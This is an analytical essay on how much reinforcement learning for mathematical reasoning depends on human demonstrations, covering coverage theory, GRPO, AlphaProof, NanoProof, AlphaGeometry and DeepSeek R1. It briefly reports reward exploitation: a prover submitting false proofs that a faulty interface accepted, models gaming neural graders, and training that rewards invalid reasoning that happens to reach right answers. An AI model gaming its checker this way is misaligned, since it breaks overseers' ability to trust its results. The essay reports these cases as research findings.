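In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of making training data. A developer uses computing power to find solutions that pass a check, then trains the model to predict them. The model must already have some chance of finding a correct solution. Patel concludes that developers need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories", meaning records of experts doing the work, in every field and skill. He estimates that each skill requires hundreds of experts or more.

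As further evidence, Patel cites a report that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. Patel infers that data drives most of the progress, because rivals can easily copy data by querying a public model but can't easily copy training tricks this way. The copied data, however, is text written by a model. The short lag suggests that good data matters a great deal, and also that a developer who needs the same data later may not have to hire the experts.

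The premise about prior chance is sound, but the conclusion also requires that only demonstrations can raise the success rate enough. That is less certain, particularly in mathematics. Patel's examples are mostly office tasks, such as formatting documents and drafting securities filings, whereas mathematics has checkable problems at every level from school to research.

The most obvious substitute is more sampling. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, about 820 rollouts would give a 56% chance of at least one success, the same as 16 rollouts at 1 in 20. This takes a lot of compute but is possible. A large problem set also helps. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 success rate on each of 144,000 problems, one pass with 16 rollouts per problem would produce at least one success on about 2,300 of them, and learning from those could raise the success rate on the rest. At a success rate of one in a billion,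 neither approach is practical.

A small experiment in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) shows how much reinforcement learning can depend on whether the model sometimes succeeds before training. The model had to press coloured buttons in the right order. When the code was green-blue-red, it succeeded in 60% of its first attempts, and GRPO with groups of 16 raised its success rate to 100% within eight updates. When the code was red-red-green, groups of 256 contained no success and the model never improved. Independent samples can repeat the same failures indefinitely, whereas a person would rule out combinations already tried.

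Partial credit can help if it measures something other than complete success. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained models to write programs that had to pass a set of tests. Rewarding only programs that passed every test failed. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed got learning started, but progress soon levelled off, and under 1% of programs passed every test during this warm-up. Switching at that point to rewarding only complete success worked. Most mathematics problems have no equivalent set of tests, so giving partial credit would require someone to write a rubric or train a model to grade the steps.

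Prakash and Buvanesh tested substitutes on a search puzzle. The model receives a shuffled list of connections in a star-shaped graph, with ten arms of ten nodes each, and must give the path from the centre to the end of one arm. A model with 1.5 billion parameters never succeeded. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, as expected, and so did three methods meant to make better use of rare rewards. Two of these score each intermediate step by how often attempts that continue from it succeed. If no continuation succeeds, every step scores zero, so the scores add no information to the original reward. When stronger models finished the attempts, 50% to 60% of steps received non-zero scores, but the trained model still failed and often just repeated characters.

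The model learned to solve the large graphs, with no change to the algorithm, when the training data included an equal share of easier graphs with five arms of five nodes. A model trained only on these easier graphs solved about 65% of the large ones. Training on other easier graphs led to habits that did not help on the large ones. With two arms of five nodes, the model learned to check two arms and then answer, and with five arms of two nodes, it learned a simple lookup. Mixing all the sizes together worked, which is useful because developers rarely know in advance which problems are at the right level.

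This result contradicts a strong version of the claim in *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) that a model learning only from its own attempts can't get past its initial upper limit. The limit holds when the model trains on one problem alone, but training on related problems can raise it. The graph puzzle is a favourable case, however, because the large version needs no outside knowledge, only more steps of the procedure that solves the small one. Proving a hard theorem may require an idea that appears in none of the easier exercises, and Prakash and Buvanesh leave open how far their finding extends to mathematics.

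A developer who has a solution may need to show the model only part of it. *Max Out GRPO Signal* gives the model the opening of a reference solution and has it work out the rest. Longer openings nearly always raise the success rate, so the developer can choose a length at which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. This allowed the model to learn from a substantial share of the problems that had previously been too hard.

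A model may even be able to learn from reviewing its failures. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, published in 2026, trained a model on its own reviews of failed attempts at two programming tasks, after it had failed all 64 attempts at each. After 40 updates, it succeeded 1.75% of the time on one task and 3.29% on the other. At those rates, a group of 16 attempts would have a 25% or 41% chance of containing a success, which is enough for GRPO to continue the training. However, the model's success rate before training may have been as high as 1%, since a model with that rate would fail 64 times in a row about half the time.

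Patel's argument is therefore strongest for skills that lack checkable tasks of gradually increasing difficulty. Mathematics has such tasks, so practice problems can replace many worked solutions, though people created most of those problems.

### What the theory says about coverage

Theorists use the term coverage for how much probability a starting model gives to good solutions. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with the coefficient

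C = max π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x),

where π_ref is the starting model, π* is the best model allowing for the drift penalty, and the maximum is over all problems x and responses y. If the best model would write a certain solution half the time and the starting model writes it once in 2,000 attempts, the ratio is 1,000. A large C means poor coverage.

One proof shows that a learner may have to draw about C samples, up to a cap that depends on the drift penalty, unless it obtains rewards for a sizeable fraction of all possible responses. The proof uses a case in which the starting model rarely writes the only good response. The learner can either keep sampling until that response appears or search through the model's possible settings, which takes exponentially long.

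The number of rewards, by contrast, need not grow with C. An algorithm from Foster and colleagues generates many responses but obtains rewards only for the informative ones. This would save a lot of work where a human expert has to grade each answer. It saves little in mathematics with automatic checking, where generating the attempts usually takes most of the compute.

These theorems assume that training only changes the weights on a fixed set of features, roughly like training the last layer of a network, and that the best model can be expressed this way. They also assume that the learner can access the model only by sampling from it. The lower bound is for the worst case on a single problem, so it doesn't rule out reaching a hard solution through easier ones, as in the graph experiment.

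Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask what kind of imitation produces good coverage. For a number of attempts N, they define

Cov_N = P[ π_D(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ],

where π_D is the source of the training text, π̂ is the model that learned from it, and the responses y come from π_D. This is the share of the source's responses that the model makes at least N times rarer than the source does, so a low value is good. Suppose experts use four methods equally often, and the model uses three of them regularly but the fourth only 0.1% of the time. The ratio for the fourth method is 0.25/0.001 = 250. Cov_100 is then 25%, because 100 attempts would probably miss that method, while Cov_1000 is zero.

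Chen, Huang and colleagues show that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for success when a developer samples about N responses and keeps the best. For GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. They also prove that training a model to predict the next token improves coverage, and that coverage can improve faster than the average loss. The proof assumes that the training text contains good solutions reasonably often and that the model family can represent the text's distribution.

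In the same work's experiments on a graph task, longer training kept bringing the model closer, on average, to the distribution its training data came from, but coverage sometimes got worse. The checkpoint with the lowest loss may therefore be a poor starting point for reinforcement learning. Testing pass@k before choosing a checkpoint would be a sensible precaution.

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) study what happens when good demonstrations are rare. The model's main task is to multiply a list of numbers, each +1 or −1. Some training examples show the running product after each number, and the rest give only the final answer. The model learns the step-by-step version easily. It can't learn to produce the answer directly, so when it skips the steps it guesses and is right half the time.

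If a fraction p of the examples show the steps, the imitating model works step by step with probability p. Expert iteration keeps all of those attempts but only half of the guesses, so the new fraction is

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p).

The odds of working step by step double each round. Starting from p = 0.25, the fraction of step-by-step answers rises to 0.40, 0.57 and 0.73. Once it passes 1/3, a model that always outputs its most probable token writes out the steps and gets every answer right. From a starting fraction of 1 in 1,000, passing 1/3 would take nine rounds.

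Their experiments with lists of 50 numbers match this. When a quarter of the examples showed the steps, a model that always output its most probable token was still no more accurate than chance after 12.8 million training sequences. A short period of reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to 100%. The proof covers a simplified linear model and a reward that checks every step, and it requires that the share of examples showing the steps not shrink exponentially as the list gets longer. In a harder experiment on multiplying seven-digit numbers, where only 10% of the examples showed the working, the model never learned to produce the working, and reinforcement learning did not help.

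Tsilivis and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, on GSM8K with worked solutions in only 5% of the examples. With reinforcement learning, it quickly matched a model fine-tuned on all the solutions, and then surpassed it. Its answers at first became more like the few worked solutions but later looked quite different, probably because the model was drawing on its general training. A small set of demonstrations was enough in this case, but the model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics.

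### How a model can pass its demonstrators

Reinforcement learning can correct a mistake that a model has learned from most of the writers in its training data. Suppose 95% of writers go wrong at a difficult step and 5% get it right. If a model that imitates them samples 16 attempts, there is a 56% chance that at least one is right, and the reward then favours the minority's method. Over many rounds, the model can become more reliable than almost everyone it learned from. This requires varied attempts and a check that doesn't depend on majority opinion.

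A model can also combine steps that no demonstrator has put together. If a proof has ten steps, each familiar from a different textbook, and the model picks the right step half the time, it completes the proof about once in 1,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the chance at each step to 75%, it succeeds about once in 18 attempts. Prakash and Buvanesh explain their graph results similarly, suggesting that the model learns whole skills, such as following an arm to its end and backtracking, and then searches among skills instead of single tokens.

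Theory gives some support for this. Foster and colleagues show that, under an additional assumption, a learner that explores step by step can depend on coverage of each step instead of the whole response. In the ten-step proof, the ratio is 2 at each step but 1,024 for the complete argument. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, credits recent AI results in mathematics partly to "a superhuman capacity to connect ideas from lots of adjacent domains". That description of the results doesn't identify which stage of training produced the capacity.

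The model needs harder problems to keep improving. When it solves a problem 99.9% of the time, about 98% of groups of 16 attempts contain no failure, and it learns nothing from them. By then, it may solve a problem that was hopeless a month earlier often enough to learn from it. Developers can move on to harder problems or make old ones harder, as *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) does by starting the model from the opening of a failed attempt. AlphaProof goes further and trains on variations of the problem it is trying to solve. Demonstrations may then be necessary only in the early stages, but every stage needs problems and a trustworthy way to check the solutions.

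### How the training breaks down

Reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable but also reduces the variety of its solutions. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method 30% of the time and by an unusual one 1% of the time. Both earn the same reward, but the common method is reinforced 30 times as often because it appears 30 times as often. The unusual method appears in only 15% of groups of 16 rollouts. In the other groups, raising the probability of the common method lowers the probability of everything else, including the unusual method. Once all 16 rollouts succeed, the reward no longer provides a signal that could restore the unusual method, which may have been the only one that would work on a harder problem.

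In principle, expert iteration preserves more variety. With unlimited samples and a perfect fit, it would keep the two methods at their ratio of 30 to 1, because it filters out only wrong answers. With finite samples, it can still lose rare methods by chance. The drift penalty preserves some variety by pulling the model back towards its starting point, but it also holds back useful changes, and some developers drop it. Another remedy is to reward a model for getting at least one of N attempts right. When Prakash and Buvanesh tried this on puzzles that their model almost always failed, the very large penalties for failure made training unstable, and the model's answers degenerated into repeated characters. This reward did work on easy puzzles, where the model already succeeded about 20% of the time.

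The damage from a wrong answer key depends on whether the model ever produces the wrong answer. If it never does, every rollout fails and the only effect is wasted computation. A key that matches a plausible mistake is worse. In the soda problem, the correct answer is 14 but the written solution gives 11. If 15 rollouts answer 14 and one makes the same mistake as the writer, the mistaken rollout gets an advantage of 3.87 and each correct one gets −0.26. This happens because GRPO pushes hardest towards rare successes, including rare errors that a wrong key marks as correct.

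*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) rewards solutions for their format and length without using an answer key, which avoids the problem of wrong keys. But this reward contains no information about which answer is right, so any improvement in accuracy would have to come from ability the model already had.

Finally, a correct answer key can reward bad reasoning. In the multiplication task with +1 and −1, training favors careful work over lucky guesses because careful work succeeds twice as often. That difference mostly disappears when a shortcut works on nearly all the training problems. Suppose 12 of 16 rollouts reach the right answer, four of them by an invalid argument. All 12 get an advantage of 0.58, so the invalid argument becomes more likely along with the valid ones. Harder problems may eventually expose the flaw, but only if the shortcut gives a wrong answer on them.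 Otherwise something such as a verifier or Lean has to check the reasoning itself.

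## Formal proof: AlphaProof and systems like it

Lean checks the argument itself, so training can reward a proof that has no final number to compare. AlphaProof, which DeepMind built on ideas from its Go programs, is the best-known system trained this way. It first imitated human proofs and then practised on an enormous number of problems, so it is a good test of what people must contribute to each stage.

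### A proof as a sequence of moves

In Lean, a theorem starts as a goal. A proof is usually a list of commands called tactics, each of which closes a goal or replaces it with others that should be easier. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, an open rebuild of AlphaProof's design, illustrate this with the theorem that n < 2n for every whole number n above 0. A slightly shortened version of their proof runs as follows:

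| Move | What is left to prove |
|---|---|
| (start) | If n > 0, then n < 2n |
| intro h | n < 2n, with the assumption h that n > 0 |
| cases n | A: 0 < 2·0, assuming 0 > 0. B: k + 1 < 2(k + 1) |
| apply h | B |
| apply Nat.le_trans | k + 2 ≤ c and c ≤ 2(k + 1), for some number c |
| exact k + 2 | k + 2 ≤ k + 2 and k + 2 ≤ 2(k + 1) |
| rfl | k + 2 ≤ 2(k + 1) |
| linarith | Nothing |

The second move splits the problem into case A, where n = 0, and case B, where n = k + 1. Case A is impossible, and its assumption is the same as its goal, so one move closes it. In case B, Lean treats "less than" as "at least one less", which turns k + 1 into k + 2. The prover then has to supply an intermediate number c. Lean doesn't determine which number to try, so Polu and colleagues called the set of possible moves infinite. The last move calls a routine for linear inequalities, which could have handled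 nearly the whole theorem by itself.

A language model can construct a proof in Lean by reading the open goals and writing the next tactic as text. If the tactic does not apply, Lean returns an error and the model can try another. When no goals remain, the kernel, a small trusted part of Lean, checks the complete proof. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), the reward for a whole proof is 1 if it passes and 0 otherwise. An invalid argument for a true conclusion therefore earns nothing, whereas faulty reasoning that reaches the $616 answer in the Mrs. Lim problem can still earn a reward.

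### What the checker misses

The kernel is very reliable, but a prover can exploit faults in the software around it. The interface that Kripner and Straka first used did not run the kernel's check on each move. Their prover found 12 false proofs that the interface accepted but Lean itself rejects. The proofs were for problems in the validation half of MiniF2F, a benchmark of 488 olympiad and undergraduate problems, so about 5% of the 244 problems in that half would have been wrongly counted as solved. Kripner and Straka now check each new piece of a proof as the prover adds it, and run every finished proof through Lean separately.

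No change to the software can catch a mistranslated problem, because the kernel checks a proof only against the Lean statement, not against the problem the translator had in mind. For natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so a translator who writes "a − b + b = a" for natural numbers has written a false statement, although the same formula is true for integers. Mistakes can also make a problem too easy. If the translation includes two contradictory assumptions, anything follows from them, and a two-line proof will pass. MiniF2F contained translation errors that other researchers later corrected.

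Such errors do much less harm in training than in testing. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, point out that a mistranslated problem is still a precise mathematical statement, so a prover can train on it and receive a correct reward. At worst, the exercise is usually pointless. But a proof of a different statement is worthless when the aim is to solve a particular problem.

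### AlphaProof's start from human proofs

AlphaProof's training has four stages, plus a fifth for hard problems. NanoProof follows most of the same plan on a small budget. The table gives the amount of computing in TPU-days, where one TPU-day is the work one of Google's AI chips does in a day.

| Stage | AlphaProof | NanoProof |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Hundreds of billions of tokens of code and mathematics | 10 billion tokens of mathematics and code |
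| Fine-tuning on human proofs | Proof steps from Mathlib | 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib |
| Problems for practice | About 80 million Lean statements, which took 100,000 TPU-days to make | 96,967 Lean statements from an existing collection |
| Main reinforcement learning | 80,000 TPU-days | 45 hours on four accelerators |
| Reinforcement learning on one hard problem | 500 TPU-days per problem | None |

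During fine-tuning, the model takes the goals at one point in a human proof as input and learns to predict the next tactic. The proofs come from Mathlib, Lean's standard library, for which volunteers have written more than 124,000 definitions and 255,000 proofs.

These proofs needed a lot of preparation before a step-by-step prover could learn from them. People write proofs to be easy to read and maintain, so they pack several steps into one line or nest one proof inside another. Kripner and Straka wrote a program that breaks such lines into small steps, records which goal each step affects, and runs the result through Lean again. The conversion failed for about 9.5% of the tactic proofs. The remaining 92,927 contain roughly 287,000 steps, about three each. Kripner and Straka held back a tenth of the files for validation, leaving the 258,000 steps in the table.

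Imitation took far less compute than the training that followed. Kripner and Straka put AlphaProof's initial training at 10 TPU-days. That looks too low to include pre-training, since training even a 1-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens would take about 15 TPU-days at the chip's full speed. The figure probably covers only the fine-tuning on human proofs.

Kripner and Straka consider this stage necessary because writing valid and varied tactics is hard. They also kept human proofs as 10% of the training data during reinforcement learning, to keep the training stable. But they saw no improvement from an extra round of training on 64 million tokens of human-written Lean code between pre-training and fine-tuning.

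### Translating a million problems

Mathlib is small compared with the data used to train language models, and its theorems are not a set of exercises graded by difficulty, so DeepMind turned to problems written in ordinary language. Thomas Hubert of DeepMind said in a briefing that the researchers fine-tuned Gemini, Google's general language model, to translate one million problem statements from English into Lean (Axios, *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz*, 2024). The problems ranged from middle school to olympiad level. According to Chen and Jiang, the translation produced about 80 million Lean statements, an average of 80 for each original problem.

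AlphaProof tried both to prove and to disprove each statement. This makes automatic translation far more useful, because the prover can still train on a mistranslation that turns a true claim into a false one. If it finds a counterexample and Lean accepts it, the disproof is as useful for training as a proof.

The translation took 100,000 TPU-days of computing, more than the 80,000 used for the main round of practice. DeepMind did this to reuse problems that people had already written, which suggests that good exercises are hard to obtain any other way. NanoProof avoided this computation by taking its statements from NuminaMath-LEAN, a collection in which people had translated a sizable part by hand.

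### Practice with search

In the main loop, AlphaProof's network outputs probabilities for the next tactic and an estimate of how many more tactics the proof needs. A search uses both, much as in Go. It runs several tactics in Lean from a given position, discards those that fail, and explores further where the estimates look good.

Search can greatly raise the chance of finding a proof. Suppose the network picks the right tactic 20% of the time at each of five steps. It would complete the proof in about one of every 3,000 attempts. If it instead samples six tactics in each position, at least one is right 74% of the time, and the full tree has about a 22% chance of containing a proof. That tree may have 7,776 branches at the bottom, so the search uses the estimates to explore the promising ones first. Training on the proofs it finds makes the network more likely to pick the right tactics,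 so the search can look for harder proofs.

The prover loses 1 point for each tactic. When a tactic splits the goal, only the longest branch counts, so the proof that n < 2n scores −5 although it uses seven tactics. This rewards short proofs and proofs that divide a problem evenly. The search starts with the branch that looks hardest, since solving the easier ones doesn't prove the goal if the hardest one fails.

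A program called the matchmaker chooses which statements the prover practises on. NanoProof's version gives lower priority to statements that the prover has solved several times in a row and to those it has never solved after a number of attempts. The prover therefore practises mostly on statements it solves only some of the time.

Kripner and Straka ran the loop three times. After 45 hours, the prover solved between 51.2% and 51.6% of the validation problems, and a selected checkpoint solved 50.8% of the test problems within 16 attempts. The prover tended to repeat itself. In a representative run, 32% of positions had fewer tactics to explore than intended because the network had written the same one more than once. Making the first tokens more varied raised the validation score by 2.0 percentage points when the search was very short. The same loss of variety affects models answering in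 ordinary language, and here it directly limits the search.

AlphaProof's main loop alone used about 17,000 times as much compute as NanoProof's entire training and evaluation. NanoProof can't solve olympiad problems, but practice alone can't explain this gap in ability, because AlphaProof also had far more text and statements.

### Reinforcement learning on a single problem

The trained prover cannot solve some problems even after a long search. For these, AlphaProof uses test-time reinforcement learning, in which it continues to train while it works on one problem. A language model writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations, problems with an extra condition and analogous problems in another area. Hubert and colleagues describe millions of variants for each problem. The prover practises on them and on the original problem until it finds a proof.

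The easier variants serve the same purpose as the smaller graphs in Prakash and Buvanesh's experiment, but a language model generates them, and the prover's attempts show which ones it can solve. Chen and Jiang report that the extra training often leads to strategies that the general prover doesn't find even after days of searching.

It also takes a lot of compute. At 500 TPU-days per problem, running it on all 244 MiniF2F test problems would take 122,000 TPU-days, about 1.5 times as much as the main loop. An extension of Kimina-Prover, another Lean prover, also uses test-time reinforcement learning, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026).

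### The 2024 Olympiad

In July 2024, DeepMind tested AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem. One of these was the contest's hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

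Two mathematicians with olympiad experience, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, graded the solutions. All four received full marks, for a total of 28 out of 42 points. This was the top silver score, one point below the gold threshold, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

The systems worked under easier conditions than the students in some ways. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, which removed the risk of proving the wrong statement. The students had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others.

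AlphaProof also had help finding the answers. Four of the problems asked contestants to find something, such as all functions with a certain property, and then prove it correct. Wieser's forum thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025) quotes the *Nature* paper on this step. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with access to Python and some hand-written examples, generated hundreds of candidate answers, and the correct one was among them every time. This help was probably not decisive, since AlphaProof still could not prove one of the four, a combinatorics problem.

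The result shows that the complete system could find proofs that most of the world's best young mathematicians missed. It provides little evidence of how much each stage contributed, because AlphaProof had gone through all of them before the contest and kept training during it.

### Silver and Sutton's argument

AlphaProof soon became a leading example in a broader argument about AI that learns from experience. David Silver, who worked on the Go programs and advised the AlphaProof team, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* in 2025. It divides recent AI into eras of simulation, human data and experience. In the third era, systems learn mainly from the results of their own actions. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* reports that Silver and Sutton date this era from AlphaProof.

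Their evidence is that the machine-made proofs far outnumber the human proofs used at the start. *Learning from experience* (2026), a reinforcement learning engineer's summary, gives the numbers as about 100,000 human proofs and 100 million generated ones. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* instead mentions over 100 million additional proof steps.

The human figure is plausible. Kripner and Straka converted 92,927 of Mathlib's tactic proofs and failed to convert 9.5%, which implies a total of about 103,000. The machine-made body of proof is about 1,000 times as large as the human one if the machine figure counts complete proofs, and about 350 times as large if it counts steps. Either way, AlphaProof learned from far more machine-made proof than human proof.

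Counting proofs may still exaggerate how much new material there was. Provers pad their proofs with tactics that achieve nothing. NanoProof once took 30 tactics to show that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i), and a program cut the proof to three. In a representative run, the program shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. AlphaProof's 100 million proofs may be less padded, but it is unlikely that each is as useful to a learner as a proof that a mathematician chose to put in a library.

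A more serious problem for the argument is that people supplied more than proofs. They wrote the million problems from which the 80 million statements were derived, and much of the text from which the prover and Gemini first learned mathematics. They also wrote the definitions and theorems in Mathlib, which AlphaProof uses whenever it cites a known result. DeepMind's announcement credits the contributors to Lean and Mathlib, without whom AlphaProof "wouldn't have been possible".

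AlphaProof was weak in areas that Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, covered thinly. Chen and Jiang explain that DeepMind gave the geometry problem to a separate system because Mathlib had too little olympiad-style geometry. Practice in Lean would not have helped until someone added the missing definitions.

Silver and Sutton's example therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a prover with a reliable checker needs few human proofs compared with the number it can find for itself. It may still need very many human-written problems, and a human-written library that defines the concepts in them.

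### Geometry without human proofs

DeepMind's first AlphaGeometry went further in removing human demonstrations. Geometry proofs that a machine can check are scarce, so Trinh, Wu and He (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, had a program synthesise theorems and their proofs instead of translating more existing proofs. The program draws random figures and works out facts that must hold in them, and each fact with its derivation becomes a training example. Chen and Jiang put the number of examples at over 100 million.

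The system combines a symbolic engine, which applies the rules of geometry, with a language model, which suggests new points or lines when the engine gets stuck. For the 2024 Olympiad problem, AlphaGeometry 2 added a point E so that the angle AEB was a right angle, which created many pairs of similar triangles. It solved the problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language.

AlphaGeometry could solve 53% of the Olympiad's geometry problems from the previous 25 years, and its successor could solve 83%, according to Google DeepMind. The successor trained on about ten times as much synthetic data, but it also had an engine a hundred times faster and a better search, so the extra data doesn't account for all of the improvement.

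AlphaGeometry's language model learned by imitation, with no reinforcement learning. Its success shows that demonstrations can be valuable without coming from people. People supplied the language for describing figures and the rules for reasoning about them. In plane geometry, those rules are few enough to program and strong enough to derive interesting theorems from random figures. Most of mathematics has no comparable way to generate interesting theorems. Random deductions from the axioms of arithmetic would produce endless true statements that aren't worth practising on, which is presumably why AlphaProof started from a million human problems.

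### Provers before and after AlphaProof

Provers practiced on statements without proofs before AlphaProof. In 2022, Polu and colleagues at OpenAI gave a Lean prover statements of varied difficulty. It solved some of the easier ones, trained on its own proofs by expert iteration, and could then solve harder ones. The researchers called this statement curriculum learning. People had to choose a suitable range of statements but didn't have to prove them. AlphaProof uses the same idea, but its statements are translated automatically instead of picked by hand, and its search is stronger.

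Many later provers write a whole proof as text, often after a long chain of thought, and then have Lean check it, instead of searching over single moves. Goedel-Prover-V2, from 2025, was trained on synthetic problems of graded difficulty and learned to correct its own proofs. It solves 88.1% of the MiniF2F test problems within 32 attempts per problem. Seed-Prover, from the same year, reaches 99.6%, so the benchmark can no longer separate the best systems.

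These provers start from large general language models, which makes the imitation stage much bigger. BFS-Prover, which searches move by move, scored 73% on MiniF2F starting from a model trained on about 18 trillion tokens. Kripner and Straka estimate that this pre-training alone used about 2,000 times as much compute as all of NanoProof. A small library of Lean proofs can be enough for fine-tuning partly because the model has already been trained on so much other mathematics and code.

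By 2026, the hardest common test was the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates with 12 problems a year. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 2025 problems and AxiomProver solved all 12. Seed-Prover 1.5 uses tools during training. The same paper describes Harmonic's Aristotle, which combines a fine-tuned model, an AlphaProof-like search and reasoning in ordinary language, and reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad.

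Other systems matched these Putnam results without any training of their own. Numina-Lean-Agent, which also solved all 12 problems, connects Claude Code, a general programming agent, to tools for Lean. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) also used no fine-tuning or special reinforcement learning. One agent plans the proof, another checks the plan and a third writes the Lean code. If the code fails, the system revises the plan. It solved all 12 Putnam problems and proved 10 of 23 theorems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, while the strongest published open-source alternative proved 8 of the 23.

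Practice still matters, since developers train general models with reinforcement learning too. But a model no longer has to be a specialized Lean prover to get that practice. It can learn to reason mostly in ordinary language and use Lean to check and repair its work when it has a theorem to prove.

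## Reasoning in ordinary language, trained with and without human examples

A model that works in ordinary language usually has nothing like Lean to check its steps, so its reward depends on the final answer. DeepSeek trained two models this way from the same base model and released them in January 2025. R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning, while R1 first had a small round of supervised fine-tuning, called a cold start. People wrote very little of the cold-start material, so comparing the two models doesn't cleanly test whether a model needs human examples.

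### R1-Zero's practice

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* version of DeepSeek's account, describes how R1-Zero was trained. The researchers prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between set markers. A program gave equally weighted rewards for a correct answer and for following this format, but nothing graded the reasoning itself. In each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. The researchers did not use a neural network as a grader because they had seen models learn to exploit one during long training.

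The mathematics questions came from exams and competitions, and ranged in difficulty from regional contests to international olympiads. DeepSeek lists 26,000 of them, alongside questions on code, science and logic. It left out proofs because they are hard to check. The size of R1-Zero's question set is unclear. Guo and colleagues count the 10,400 training steps as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 questions, but the reasoning questions listed in *DeepSeek-R1* total fewer than 90,000.

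R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, with one attempt per problem, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking its most common answer among 16 attempts raised the score to 86.7%. On MATH, the model quickly reached 90% to 95% on the easier problems and stayed there, while its accuracy on the hardest level climbed from about 55% to 90%.

The model's responses also grew longer, and it checked its work and tried other approaches more often. The number of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues present this as the model discovering how to reflect. However, they also doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, and scores and response lengths jumped at that point. Part of the late surge may come from the model having more room to write.

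The practice took about 101,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek values at $202,000. That excludes the cost of training the base model.

### How DeepSeek made the cold start

R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single response. Its reinforcement learning covered only reasoning tasks, so it was also weak at writing and following instructions.

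DeepSeek made the cold-start examples for R1 mostly from R1-Zero's own output:

1. The researchers collected thousands of varied questions and had R1-Zero attempt each one several times.
2. A program kept the attempts with correct answers and removed those with repetition or mixed languages.
3. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style.
4. A language model rewrote further examples in the same style, using the annotators' versions as a guide. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, tidied the formatting, translated reasoning into the language of the question, and wrote a readable solution to go with it.
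5. People checked the results.

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek put the number of examples in the thousands, while *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts it at over 100,000. DeepSeek's figure seems more reliable, and it fits the company's explanation that the set was too small to preserve all of R1-Zero's ability.

The annotators therefore mainly contributed a tone of voice, not the mathematics. DeepSeek calls the motivation "primarily product-driven". Users preferred reasoning that sounded like a person thinking, so the examples use "I", whereas R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns. The company warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that the vivid reasoning mostly reflects DeepSeek's design choices. R1's humanlike phrasing came partly from human editing, not just from reinforcement learning.

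### What the cold start did to the scores

After the cold start, R1 went through three more stages. The first was reinforcement learning on reasoning. In the second, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 correct reasoning examples from the resulting model, added 200,000 examples of other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on them. The third was a shorter round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. In the table, CNMO is a Chinese high school olympiad, and the last column is a test of following instructions.

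| Model or stage | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | MATH-500 | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 95.9% | 46.6% |
| R1 after the cold start | 59.0% | 58.0% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| R1 after reasoning practice | 74.0% | 73.9% | 95.9% | 72.0% |
| R1 after the second fine-tuning | 78.1% | 77.3% | 95.4% | 78.1% |
| R1, finished | 79.8% | 78.8% | 97.3% | 83.3% |

The cold start achieved its purpose, raising the instruction score by 25 points, but it did not make the final model clearly better at mathematics. R1 scored about half a problem higher than R1-Zero on the 30-problem AIME and well below it on the Chinese olympiad. DeepSeek attributes the initial drop to the small number of examples. The rewriting may also have removed something useful, and DeepSeek acknowledges that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond what people would think to write. The table is not enough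 to separate these explanations, because the two models also differed in their later training.

In the second row, training on a few thousand examples raised the base model's AIME result from 15.6%, its score at the start of R1-Zero's training, to 59.0%. Once a model had produced this small set of texts, training on them gave the base model most of the benefit of millions of attempts.

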